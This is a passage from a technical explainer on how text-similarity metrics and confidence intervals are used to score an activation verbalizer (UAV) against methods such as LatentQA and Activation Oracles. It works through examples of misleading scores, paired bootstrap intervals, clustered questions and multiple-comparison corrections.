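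Rearranging the formula gives the unrescaled score, F = b + (1 − b) × the rescaled score. Without the embedding model, b is unknown for the UAV results, so the conversion below uses three assumed values and is only illustrative.

| Assumed b | SelfIE on fact questions, raw | UAV on fact questions, raw | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
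| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The two methods differ by 0.717 after rescaling. With a baseline of 0.9, the same gap is 0.07 on the raw scale. Neither number is more correct. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the methods or how strongly the scores correlate with human ratings, and it stretches the differences and the standard deviations by the same factor.

Rescaling changes the ratios between scores, so those ratios are meaningless. In the "Classification" column for Llama activations, UAV with a Llama decoder averages 0.356 and Patchscopes averages 0.016. UAV's score is 22 times as high, but if the baseline were 0.8, its raw score would be only 8% higher. Similarly, 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point at which water freezes.

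Differences between BERTScores can be compared with each other. On the fact questions about Qwen3-4B activations, UAV is 0.216 ahead of Activation Oracles and 0.025 ahead of LatentQA. The first lead is almost nine times the second, whatever b is. Comparing a BERTScore with a ROUGE-L score makes no sense, because the two scales have different zero points. UAV's overall averages of 0.344 for BERTScore and 0.254 for ROUGE-L therefore don't show that it conveys meaning better than it matches wording.

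### Which settings a paper should report

To reproduce a BERTScore, a reader needs to know the embedding model, the layer, whether the scores are rescaled, and whether rare words get extra weight. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026), which shares several authors with the UAV paper, reports all four. It takes vectors from layer 40 of Microsoft's deberta-xlarge-mnli, applies the English rescaling, and does not give rare words extra weight.

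Their method reconstructs the source text from an activation, and they also scored 240,000 reconstructions against the original texts. The 5th percentile of the rescaled scores was 0.104 and the 95th was 0.853, so scores for real outputs can cover most of the range from 0 to 1. To use BERTScore as a training reward, they rescaled it again so that the 5th percentile became zero.

The UAV scores may come from the same settings, since the two teams overlap, but the UAV paper doesn't confirm this. Even if they did, the two papers' averages wouldn't be comparable, because one paper compares short answers with references written by a language model and the other compares whole reconstructions with the source text.

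### Agreement with human ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on machine translation. Their main data, from the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation, covered 149 translation systems and included human ratings of their output. They averaged each system's BERTScores over all its sentences and measured how well these averages correlated with the human ratings. The comparison below includes BLEU, which counts shared runs of words and was then the most widely used translation metric.

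| Translation into English from | BLEU | BERTScore F1 | BERTScore F1 with rare-word weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| German | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Estonian | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Finnish | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Russian | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Turkish | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.826 |
| Chinese | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

For translation into English, BERTScore outperformed BLEU for every language except Turkish, where its recall alone had a correlation of just 0.054. There were only five Turkish-to-English systems, so a single system could have had a large effect on the result. Rare-word weighting helped a lot for Turkish and made little difference for the other languages. For translation from English into these seven languages, BERTScore F1 outperformed BLEU every time.

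These were strong results in 2019, but they are weaker evidence about scoring verbalizers than the correlations suggest. Averaging scores across a system's outputs can cancel out mistakes on individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues also found that BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than existing metrics did on single sentences, and that it did well on image captions. But translations and captions are usually full sentences, and the tests didn't include short factual answers like "France" or "Nishinari-ku".

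### Opposites, negation, numbers and names

Embedding models typically learn by predicting missing words from their context. "Increase" and "decrease" fit into many of the same sentences, as do "1994" and "1996" or "France" and "Belgium", so the vectors of such words tend to be similar. This similarity helps BERTScore recognize synonyms, but it can also raise the score of an answer with a wrong date or the opposite verb, because BERTScore has no separate step for checking whether a difference changes the meaning.

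BERTScore can also give a high score to an answer that leaves out a negation, because all the other words still match. Suppose the reference is "The court did not approve the merger" and the prediction is "The court did approve the merger". If identical words have a cosine of 0.95 and the best match for "not" has 0.60 (again, invented numbers), precision is 0.95, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.924. ROUGE-L gives nearly the same score, 0.923. In a longer sentence, the missing "not" would lower either score even less.

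Giving rare words more weight is unlikely to solve this. "Not" is a common word, so weighting makes its absence matter even less. Names and numbers are usually rarer and get more weight, but that helps little if the wrong name has an embedding close to the right one's. Embedding models also split unusual names into pieces, so "Kita-ku" and "Nishinari-ku" may share the piece "ku", as they do when ROUGE-L splits them at the hyphen.

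With very short answers, a wrong answer of the right type could score higher than a correct one. In the earlier example, "It is in northern France" had an unweighted raw score of 0.675 against the reference "France". "Belgium" would score higher than that if its cosine with "France" were 0.7, although token F1 would still rank it below the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested one kind of controlled change using PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, for instance because two names have swapped places. BERTScore handled these pairs better than the other metrics in the comparison. This result supports using contextual embeddings, but a metric that handles swapped words better than word counting does can still miss a changed number.

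### The Greek examination study

In *Pass or Fail?*, a more recent comparison, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) gave four language models Greek exam questions. One set, Prot-Ex, comes from entrance exams for selective schools, and the other, Pan-Ex, from the national university entrance exams. For the open-ended questions, they calculated each answer's BERTScore against the official or published solution. They also had another model, Gemma-3-27B, grade each answer from 0 to 1 using the solution and a marking scheme. All averages are percentages.

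| Model | Prot-Ex, BERTScore | Prot-Ex, judge | Pan-Ex, BERTScore | Pan-Ex, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.11 | 45.48 | 65.68 | 30.81 |
| KriKri-8B (a Greek version of Llama) | 68.31 | 69.93 | 64.77 | 59.33 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.36 | 83.46 | 66.88 | 74.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.29 | 84.21 | 63.86 | 75.49 |

The BERTScores all lie between 64% and 71%, while the judge's grades range from 31% to 84%. Kyriazi and colleagues conclude that BERTScore overstates how well Llama did and understates how well Gemma did. The narrow range is weak evidence for this, because a BERTScore of 66% doesn't mean 66% of the answers are correct. Raw BERTScores are usually close together anyway, and Kyriazi and colleagues don't name the embedding model or say whether they rescaled the scores.

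The order of the models is better evidence, because rescaling can't change it. On Prot-Ex, BERTScore and the judge rank all four models in the same order. On Pan-Ex, Qwen3-32B has the highest grade from the judge but the lowest BERTScore, and Llama comes second on BERTScore despite having by far the lowest grade. The judge isn't fully reliable either, since it gave a quarter of the marks to an Ancient Greek answer that was wrong. But occasional leniency probably can't explain the 45-point gap between Llama's and Qwen's grades.

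A wrong answer can get a high BERTScore. In one problem from the mathematics exam, Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them, and Orpheus gives some of his to Hypatia. She then has twice as many as before, and he has three more than she does. The problem is to find how many each had at the start. The correct answer is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia, but Llama answered 15 and 12 and got a BERTScore of 0.71.

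Those are the numbers of candies after the exchange, which the reference solution includes as an intermediate step. Most of the words and numbers in Llama's answer therefore had a close match in the reference, although Llama answered a different question. The judge correctly scored the answer 0, but wrongly claimed that 15 and 12, the numbers Orpheus and Hypatia end with, met none of the problem's conditions.

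## How single answers get misleading scores

A wrong answer about an activation can get a high score because it shares words with the reference, just as Llama's answer to the candy problem did. Zhao and colleagues print 18 of UAV's answers, grouped by ROUGE-L score into "Best", "Middle" and "Irrelevant". They note that short answers are a particular problem, because a correct one can score zero while a wrong one gets some credit.

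The only published scores for these answers are ROUGE-L. We can calculate token F1 by hand using SQuAD's text normalization, and chrF using the usual defaults, which Hugging Face's *Metric Card for chrF(++)* lists. BERTScore requires running an embedding model, so for these answers we can say only whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

### The right topic with the wrong facts

For one news passage in the UAV test set, the reference answer begins "Syria withdrew its security forces from key locations in Beirut and northern Lebanon". UAV's answer begins "Lebanese security forces are moving into a refugee camp in the south" and adds that they want to keep out Palestinian refugees. The answer correctly places the events in Lebanon, but it gets the forces, their actions and their motive wrong.

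With articles kept, the answer has 19 words and the reference has 25. Their longest common subsequence has four words, "security forces in to", so ROUGE-L is 2 × 4 / (19 + 25) = 0.182. Token F1 is 0.200. UAV's average ROUGE-L on gist questions is 0.204, so this wrong answer scores almost as well as a typical UAV summary. The wrong answer's chrF is higher, at 0.241, partly because "Lebanese" and "Lebanon" share their first five letters.

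A perfect reading of the passage wouldn't score very well either. The reference mentions Beirut and the north and east of Lebanon, which don't appear in the passage as Zhao and colleagues print it. A verbalizer that reproduced the passage's main sentence word for word would get 0.558 on token F1 and 0.409 on ROUGE-L. The wrong answer gets almost half that ROUGE-L score.

Two of the four matching words are "in" and "to", which would match in many unrelated texts. *RECOM* (2026), a study of metrics for answers to Reddit questions, measured this effect on 11,528 posts. Five language models had ROUGE-1 scores, which count matching single words, between 0.065 and 0.087 when averaged over all the reference answers to a post. With randomly paired answers, the scores were between 0.033 and 0.059, so unrelated text scored roughly half to two thirds as high as the real answers. Word pairs are much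 harder to match by chance. Mistral's average on ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, fell from 0.007 to 0.001 with random pairing.

A single wrong word lowers the score even less when the answer and the reference share a longer passage. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from SQuAD about two classes of computational problems, NP and co-NP. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the system's answer is "P is not equal to NP". This is a different claim, but its token F1 is 0.84.

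BERTScore would probably also be too high for the answer about the refugee camp, since "Lebanese" is close in meaning to "Lebanon" and "moving" is fairly close to "redeployed".

### Stock phrases

Many reference answers for tweets and chatbot messages describe the text in the third person, with openings such as "The speaker feels" or "The user is asking for". A trained verbalizer learns these openings and can earn points for them even if the rest of its answer is wrong.

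For example, one tweet reads "i wasnt feeling sociable i really wasnt", and the question is what the speaker's main feeling is. UAV wrongly answered that the speaker feels "so much more relaxed" and "so much more at ease". The answer still has a ROUGE-L of 0.276, above UAV's overall average of 0.254. That score is consistent with four matching words between the 13-word answer and a 16-word reference, and three of them are probably "The speaker feels".

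An answer's score can also depend heavily on whether the reference opens with the same words. A chatbot user asked for the names of some famous German footballers. The reference is "A list of famous German football players", while UAV's answer is that the user is requesting information about the model's identity and capabilities. The two have no words in common, so ROUGE-L is 0. If the reference were "The user is requesting a list of famous German football players", which means the same, the first four words of UAV's answer would match. ROUGE-L would then be 2 × 4 / (12 + 11) = 0.348, and token F1 would be 0.333.

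Stock phrases in the middle of a sentence can also raise the score. One scientific abstract is about growing demand for solid-state drives, a type of computer storage. UAV's answer is about demand for "high-speed and high-precision measurement instruments". Both the answer and the reference contain the words "is driven by the rapid development of", and ROUGE-L is 0.773, which puts the answer in the "Best" group even though it names the wrong product. Some of that score is deserved, because the abstract links the demand to progress in science and technology. But the words that identify the abstract's topic make up only a small part of the sentence.

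BERTScore should also give stock phrases high scores, since identical words in similar positions have very similar embeddings. Weighting rare words more heavily would probably help, because "speaker" and "user" occur in many references.

### One-word answers

When the reference and the answer are both one word, token F1 and ROUGE-L give no partial credit. One UAV passage is about the 1960 Senate election in South Carolina, which Strom Thurmond won. For a question about his political affiliation, the reference is "Democratic" and UAV's answer is "Republican". No words match, so precision, recall, token F1 and ROUGE-L are all 0.

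If the reference answer is "Democratic", the answer "Republican" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0. That is fair for a wrong answer, but "Republican" at least names a party, and an answer about measurement instruments would get the same score. "Democrat" is correct and would also get 0, unless the software uses a stemmer, which would reduce "Democratic" to "democrat" and raise the score to 1.

chrF does give partial credit, but for the spelling. "Democratic" and "Republican" both have ten letters, so precision and recall are the same at every length.

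| Length of run | Shared runs | Runs in each word | Precision and recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | e, i, c, a | 10 | 0.400 |
| 2 | ic | 9 | 0.111 |
| 3 | none | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | none | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | none | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | none | 5 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.085 |

The letter "c" occurs twice in "Democratic" but only once in "Republican", so it counts as one match. The "r" in "Democratic" doesn't match the capital "R". Precision and recall have the same average, so β makes no difference and chrF is 0.085. Lowercasing both words would add a fifth shared letter and raise the score to 0.102.

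chrF++ would also include single words, which don't match here. SacreBLEU would leave out word pairs, as *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a study of translation benchmarks, confirms. The average would therefore cover seven values instead of six, and the score would be 0.073.

chrF rarely reaches zero because single letters make up one sixth of the average, and one letter in common is enough for a positive score. Long answers contain most of the alphabet. In another UAV example, the reference is "Derby" and the answer is an unrelated sentence about being a "big brother" to a baby. That sentence contains four of the five characters in "Derby", as well as the pairs "er" and "by", so its chrF is 0.059. Only very short answers, such as "No" for "Yes", are likely to get zero.

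A low chrF is weak evidence that a verbalizer recovered anything. In the "Classification" column for Qwen3-4B activations, SelfIE's average chrF is 0.187, which is 69% of UAV's, but its average ROUGE-L is only 39% of UAV's. *Nsanku* (2026), a benchmark for translating Ghanaian languages, found a similar gap for its lower-ranked models. One version of Mistral 7B scored 4.15 out of 100 on BLEU but 19.91 on chrF. *Nsanku* takes this as a sign that models preserve the character-level form of words better than whole words. That may be partly true, but some of the 19.91 must come from letters that any two texts share.

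Numbers can cause larger scoring errors. If the reference were "1996" and the answer "1994", token F1 and ROUGE-L would be 0, but chrF would be 0.479 because the first three digits match. BERTScore is probably too high in both cases.

A word shared with the reference can also raise a wrong answer's scores considerably. If the reference were "Democratic Party", the answer "Republican Party" would get 0.5 on token F1 and ROUGE-L and 0.241 on chrF. The matching "ku" in the Kita-ku answer had the same effect.

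### Correct answers in different words

One UAV passage is about Ranger Up, an American clothing company, and the reference answer to a question about its owners is "Military veterans." Suppose a verbalizer answered "former soldiers", which most people would accept. The two answers share no words, so token F1 and ROUGE-L are both 0. The chrF score is 0.082, because they share only a few single letters and the pair "er". Calling a Democrat a Republican is wrong, but it gets almost the same chrF score, 0.085.

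Bulian and colleagues give an example from a real system. The reference answer to a SQuAD question about rising sea levels is "50–140 cm", and the system answered "0.5–1.4 m". The two ranges are equal, but token F1 is 0.

Some benchmarks, such as SQuAD, reduce the problem by accepting several answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of recall failures in language models, also accepts aliases of the reference answer. This works well for people and places with more than one name. It would help less with UAV's comprehension and gist questions, because no list can cover every way to phrase a sentence.

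Longer texts can lose points without any change in meaning. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark for turning scientific papers into policy briefs, compared an expert's section on policy implications with a version that differed only in grammar and phrasing. The ROUGE scores between the two were low.

BERTScore should do better here, since "soldiers" and "veterans" are related words. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) found that for pairs of answers without a shared word, ROUGE-L correlated very weakly with human judgments, and all the embedding-based metrics in the comparison did better. However, *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) found that embedding-based metrics did considerably worse on NQ-open, another collection of questions, than on SQuAD.

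### Answers much longer or shorter than the reference

Another SQuAD question from Bulian and colleagues is why Warsaw has so many plant species. The reference is the single word "location". One system's 13-word answer explains that Warsaw lies on the border between several large floral regions. This answer is more informative than the reference, but its token F1 is only 0.14. *'Tis but Thy Name* (2022) likewise notes that word-matching metrics penalize answers for optional but informative phrases, such as where something happened.

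The F1 formula also gives the same score if the two texts switch places. Bulian and colleagues argue that a good comparison should depend on which text is the reference. They define an answer as able to replace the reference if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. By their definition, the long answer about Warsaw could replace "location", but not the other way around.

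chrF does treat the two cases differently. The long answer scores 0.324 against "location", and "location" would score 0.107 against the long answer. This happens to agree with the definition, but only because β = 2 favours recall. A long answer full of false details would get the same benefit, provided that it also included the reference.

A short answer can score very low against a long reference. One UAV reference is a 29-word sentence saying that a tweet conveys "hostility and desire for destruction" and quoting the tweet twice. UAV answered with a similar sentence about "anger and frustration", also with quotations, and its ROUGE-L is 0.667. The one-word answer "hostility" would have used the reference's own word for the emotion, but its ROUGE-L would have been 2 × 1 / (1 + 29) = 0.067, a tenth of UAV's score. Its token F1 would have been 0.071 and its chrF 0.065.

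BERTScore probably has the same problems with length. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) warns that it may penalize wordy answers even if they contain the right information. But missing content doesn't always lower the score much. When *Sci2Pol* removed sections from a policy brief one by one, BERTScore stayed high, presumably because the remaining text still had close matches for most words. A one-word answer like "hostility", though, offers only one possible match for all 29 words, so its BERTScore would probably be low.

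### How each metric errs

In this table, "too high" and "too low" mean higher or lower than a reader would rate the answer. The BERTScore column gives expected results, because no BERTScores have been published for the UAV answers.

| Cause | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | chrF | BERTScore (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right topic, wrong facts | Too high, because topic words and common words match | Too high, though matches in a different order don't count | Too high, because related words such as "Lebanese" and "Lebanon" also match in part | Too high, because words on the same topic have similar embeddings |
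| Stock phrases | Too high, because each word of the phrase counts as much as a fact | Too high, because the phrase has the same word order in both texts | Too high, because the phrase contains many long runs of characters | Too high, because identical words match closely |
| One-word answers | Too low for a near match such as "Democrat", which gets 0 | Too low for a near match, unless a stemmer makes the words identical | Too high for a wrong answer with similar spelling, such as a nearby year | Too high for a wrong answer of the right type, such as another party |
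| Correct answer in different words | Too low, because no words match | Too low, because no words match | Too low, because only a few letters match by chance | Somewhat too low, because synonyms get most but not all of the credit |
| Very different lengths | Too low, because extra words reduce precision and missing words reduce recall | Too low, for the same reason | Too low, but less so for long answers than for short ones, because β = 2 favours recall | Too low, because many words have no close match |

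## Averages, standard deviations and confidence intervals

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports UAV's average ROUGE-L on the 700 fact questions about Qwen3-4B activations as 0.233 ± 0.327. The 0.327 is the standard deviation of the 700 individual scores, which measures how much they vary between questions. Although ± often gives the uncertainty of an average, that reading would make no sense here, because the range would start at −0.094 and ROUGE-L can't be negative.

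Zhao and colleagues explain this in a note under the table. A reader who misses the note could easily conclude that UAV's scores are too noisy to compare with anything. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist under which authors should give this kind of explanation and avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values.

### Why the standard deviation is larger than the average

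The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance between each score and the average score. On the fact questions these distances are large, because short references produce many scores of 0 and some of 1. In an invented example of 100 answers, 60 score 0, 28 score 0.4 and 12 score 1. The average is 0.232 and the standard deviation is 0.333, both close to UAV's. No answer in the example scores between 0 and 0.4, where the average lies.

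If every score s is between 0 and 1, the standard deviation can be at most √(m(1 − m)), where m is the average score. This is because s² is never larger than s, so the average of the squares is at most m, and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average of the squares minus m². The standard deviation reaches this limit only if every score is 0 or 1. For UAV's fact questions, the limit is √(0.233 × 0.767) ≈ 0.42. The actual standard deviation of 0.327 is about three quarters of that, so there must be a fair amount of partial credit too.

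In the "Classification" column, where the references are mostly sentences, UAV has a higher average and a much smaller standard deviation (0.272 ± 0.146). Most answers share at least a few words with the reference, and hardly any match it completely.

A small standard deviation can result from consistently poor answers. SelfIE scores 0.019 ± 0.034 on the fact questions because nearly all its answers score close to zero.

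### The uncertainty of an average

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The average of these 700 scores is exact for the questions in this test, but another 700 questions from that population would have given a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary between such samples.

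If the scores are independent and each has variance σ², the sum of n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

standard error = σ / √n = 0.327 / √700 ≈ 0.012

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the sample average, so here it runs from 0.209 to 0.257. If researchers repeated the evaluation with many new sets of questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's average. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error, but the standard deviation would stay about the same because extra questions don't make the scores more alike.

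For answers marked only right or wrong, the standard error is √(m(1 − m)/n). Miller points out that this formula is a common shortcut that goes wrong for scores with partial credit. It uses the largest possible standard deviation, so it tends to make confidence intervals too wide. For UAV's fact questions, it would give a standard error of 0.016 instead of 0.012. The technical report on Llama 3 used the shortcut even for F1 scores.

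The 1.96 also relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve even if the scores themselves don't. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this works for thousands of examples but usually makes the intervals much too narrow for fewer than a few hundred. The 700 fact questions should be enough, but the 100 from each source may not be.

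The averages for single sources are imprecise even by the ordinary formula. UAV's ROUGE-L is 0.319 on Wikipedia entries about people and 0.275 on those about events. If the standard deviation for each source is about 0.327, each average has a margin of error of ±0.064, so this difference could easily be chance. The BERTScore gap between people (0.475) and generic entries (0.282) is about four standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

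### Comparing two methods on the same questions

Over all 1,500 questions about Qwen3-4B activations, UAV scores 0.254 ± 0.252 on ROUGE-L and LatentQA scores 0.235 ± 0.243. Both ± ranges mainly reflect how much scores vary from question to question, so their almost complete overlap is very weak evidence about which method has the better average.

The standard errors are 0.0065 for UAV and 0.0063 for LatentQA. If the two methods had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squares:

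√(0.0065² + 0.0063²) ≈ 0.009

The difference of 0.019 is about twice its standard error, so even an unpaired comparison would slightly favour UAV. The separate 95% intervals, 0.241 to 0.267 and 0.223 to 0.247, still overlap. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two methods are equal.

UAV and LatentQA answered the same questions. A question with a one-word reference and an obscure subject is hard for both methods, and one about a well-known person may be easy for both. Subtracting LatentQA's score from UAV's on each question removes most of this shared variation.

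A paired bootstrap draws 1,500 values at random from these 1,500 differences, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It records their average, repeats this thousands of times, and usually takes the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval. For UAV and LatentQA, Zhao and colleagues report a difference of +0.019 and an interval from 0.009 to 0.028.

This interval is 0.019 wide. Dividing by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.005, compared with 0.009 without pairing. Miller gives the formula that connects the two:

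paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages, and r is the correlation between the methods' scores on the same question. Solving for r with the unrounded standard errors gives about 0.7. An unpaired comparison would need about 5,200 questions per method to be as precise as the paired one is with 1,500.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, because the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n gives practically the same answer. Both calculations need the score for every question, and readers can't recover the correlation between the two sets of scores from their published averages and standard deviations.

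### The paired results for UAV

Zhao and colleagues tested four pairs of systems on two metrics each. The comparisons with Activation Oracles and LatentQA use Qwen3-4B activations. The others are between two versions of UAV. In self-decoding, the donor model decodes its own activations, and in cross-decoding, Qwen3-4B decodes another model's activations. A positive difference favours the system named first. The win rate is the percentage of questions on which that system scores higher.

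| Comparison | Metric | Difference | 95% interval | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAV and Activation Oracles | ROUGE-L | +0.056 | 0.045 to 0.066 | 59.6% |
| | BERTScore | +0.110 | 0.097 to 0.124 | 63.6% |
| UAV and LatentQA | ROUGE-L | +0.019 | 0.009 to 0.028 | 54.0% |
| | BERTScore | +0.017 | 0.007 to 0.026 | 52.9% |
| Self- and cross-decoding, Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE-L | +0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 | 53.5% |
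| | BERTScore | +0.010 | −0.000 to 0.020 | 51.5% |
| Self- and cross-decoding, Gemma-3-4B | ROUGE-L | +0.004 | −0.006 to 0.015 | 49.4% |
| | BERTScore | −0.004 | −0.014 to 0.006 | 48.6% |

UAV clearly outscores Activation Oracles on both metrics. For Gemma, self-decoding scores slightly higher on ROUGE-L and cross-decoding slightly higher on BERTScore, but both intervals include zero. Either difference could have had the opposite sign with other questions, so the metrics don't really contradict each other.

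Zhao and colleagues describe self- and cross-decoding as "largely comparable", which is reasonable if it means any difference is probably small, but the Gemma test can't show that there is no difference. Following Miller, the smallest true difference a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 standard errors. For Gemma's ROUGE-L that is 0.015, so the test would usually miss a real difference of 0.004. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 21,000 questions.

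The win rates are harder to interpret. Each is uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points either way, and the paper doesn't specify how it counts ties, which must be common when two methods both score 0 on a short fact. If a tie counts as a win for neither side, a method can win more often than it loses and still have a win rate below 50%.

No paired test compares UAV with the earlier methods on Llama activations, where its advantage is smaller. With Llama as its own decoder, UAV averages 0.286 on ROUGE-L and LatentQA averages 0.285. With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, UAV falls to 0.274. The evidence that UAV beats LatentQA on ROUGE-L therefore comes only from Qwen3-4B activations.

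The paper also describes adapter-only transfer as slightly better than full training on Qwen3-4B activations (0.260 versus 0.254 on ROUGE-L). It gives no interval for this difference, so the two scores are best treated as equal. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.7, as UAV's and LatentQA's do, the interval would run from about −0.004 to 0.016.

### How much is 0.019?

If the confidence interval for the difference between two average scores excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but it can still be small. UAV's lead of 0.019 over LatentQA across 1,500 questions is equivalent to UAV scoring 1 and LatentQA scoring 0 on about 28 questions, with ties on all the others.

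Most of this, about 23 of the 28 points, comes from the fact questions, where UAV leads by 0.033. Its lead is only 0.008 in the "Classification" column and 0.004 in the "Gist" column. The scores therefore support only the narrow conclusion that UAV's answers to short factual questions match the references a little more often or more closely than LatentQA's.

The overall lead barely helps predict which method will do better on any single question, because the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.19, ten times the average difference. With enough questions, a test can detect a difference too small for any user to notice, so the size of a lead matters as much as whether the confidence interval includes zero.

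### Questions that share a passage

The calculations so far treat the 1,500 questions as independent, but many are about the same passages. The published examples include one question about the family of the plant *Erigeron pulchellus* and another about the plant's other name. The passages about the South Carolina election, Syria, solid-state drives and a tax circular also have more than one question each.

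The test set probably covers only about 390 passages, based on the whole training corpus's average of about 3.9 questions per passage. This estimate assumes that the test set kept the questions about each passage together, and the paper's counts suggest it did. Qwen3-14B wrote up to four fact questions for each Wikipedia passage, and a gist summary plus one to three comprehension questions for each passage from the other eight sources. If questions were kept together, each of those eight sources would need at least 25 passages, and so at least 25 gist questions, to reach 100 questions. All eight have between 25 and 28 gist questions, and four have exactly 25. Drawing questions one at a time would typically have given a wider spread, with some sources below 25.

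If UAV reads the activation from one passage well and LatentQA misreads it, UAV may score higher on all four questions about that passage. Those four results then carry less information than four from separate passages. The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per passage and ρ is the correlation between results from the same passage. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the differences in score, which Zhao and colleagues don't report. The table shows how several assumed values of ρ would change the ROUGE-L intervals with m = 3.9.

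| Assumed ρ | Widening | UAV and LatentQA | Self- and cross-decoding, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (as published) | none | 0.009 to 0.028 | 0.002 to 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.008 to 0.030 | 0.001 to 0.023 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.006 to 0.032 | −0.002 to 0.026 |
| 1 | 97% | 0.000 to 0.038 | −0.008 to 0.032 |

UAV's lead over LatentQA would survive almost any correlation. Self-decoding's lead for Llama would disappear once ρ reached about 0.15.

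Other tests give some idea of how much allowing for related items increases uncertainty. On RACE-H, a reading test with 3.3 questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for shared passages raised the standard errors of Anthropic models' average scores by 10%. On DROP, with 16 questions per passage, the standard errors tripled. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, is closer to the UAV case because it compares models with each other. Resampling whole groups of six related comparisons instead of single ones made its intervals 11% to 27% wider, and the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

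The correlation can also be much higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for school mathematics problems made by changing the details of a template. When 100 problems came from 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, which is still too low because 10 templates are too few to resample reliably. The UAV test set shouldn't have that difficulty because it has several hundred passages.

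*MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how people and models revise their beliefs about a story, has 2,415 items from 221 stories, and its bootstrap resamples the stories. Its significance test swaps the human and model scores for a whole story at a time. Zhao and colleagues could do the same with their existing scores by resampling passages instead of questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, and argues that evaluators have long had the statistics but lacked convenient software.

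### Testing several metrics and methods

A 95% confidence interval for the difference between two equally good methods will exclude zero about 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues report eight intervals. If all eight true differences were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

The real chance of at least one false positive is lower because the tests are related. ROUGE-L and BERTScore grade the same answers, so an unusually favourable set of questions would probably raise both. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on the same 400 questions. The six comparisons between them produced at least one false positive in 19% of simulations, compared with 26% for independent tests.

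The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.)

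UAV's leads over Activation Oracles and LatentQA remain significant when either correction is applied to the eight UAV intervals. Llama's self-decoding lead on ROUGE-L has a p-value of about 0.02, which is not significant under either correction. Together with the overlap in passages, this is a good reason not to rely on that lead.

The same thing happened with real data of about the same size. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three after.

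The correlation between metrics also limits how much they can confirm each other. UAV leads LatentQA by 0.019 on ROUGE-L and 0.017 on BERTScore, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one way of scoring. But both metrics score the same answers, so the two leads aren't independent evidence. Researchers who calculate all four metrics should choose a main metric beforehand, as *MuSeToM* does with accuracy, or correct for multiple comparisons.

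### Variation between training runs

Training a verbalizer also involves chance, because the random seed determines the starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs of the same method therefore produce different models. To measure this variation, Zhao and colleagues repeated UAV's question-answering training with five seeds, using roughly half the usual training data.

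| Seed | 42 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 46 | Average ± standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation loss | 1.8430 | 1.8414 | 1.8437 | 1.8443 | 1.8418 | 1.8428 ± 0.0012 |
| Perplexity | 6.316 | 6.306 | 6.320 | 6.323 | 6.308 | 6.314 ± 0.007 |

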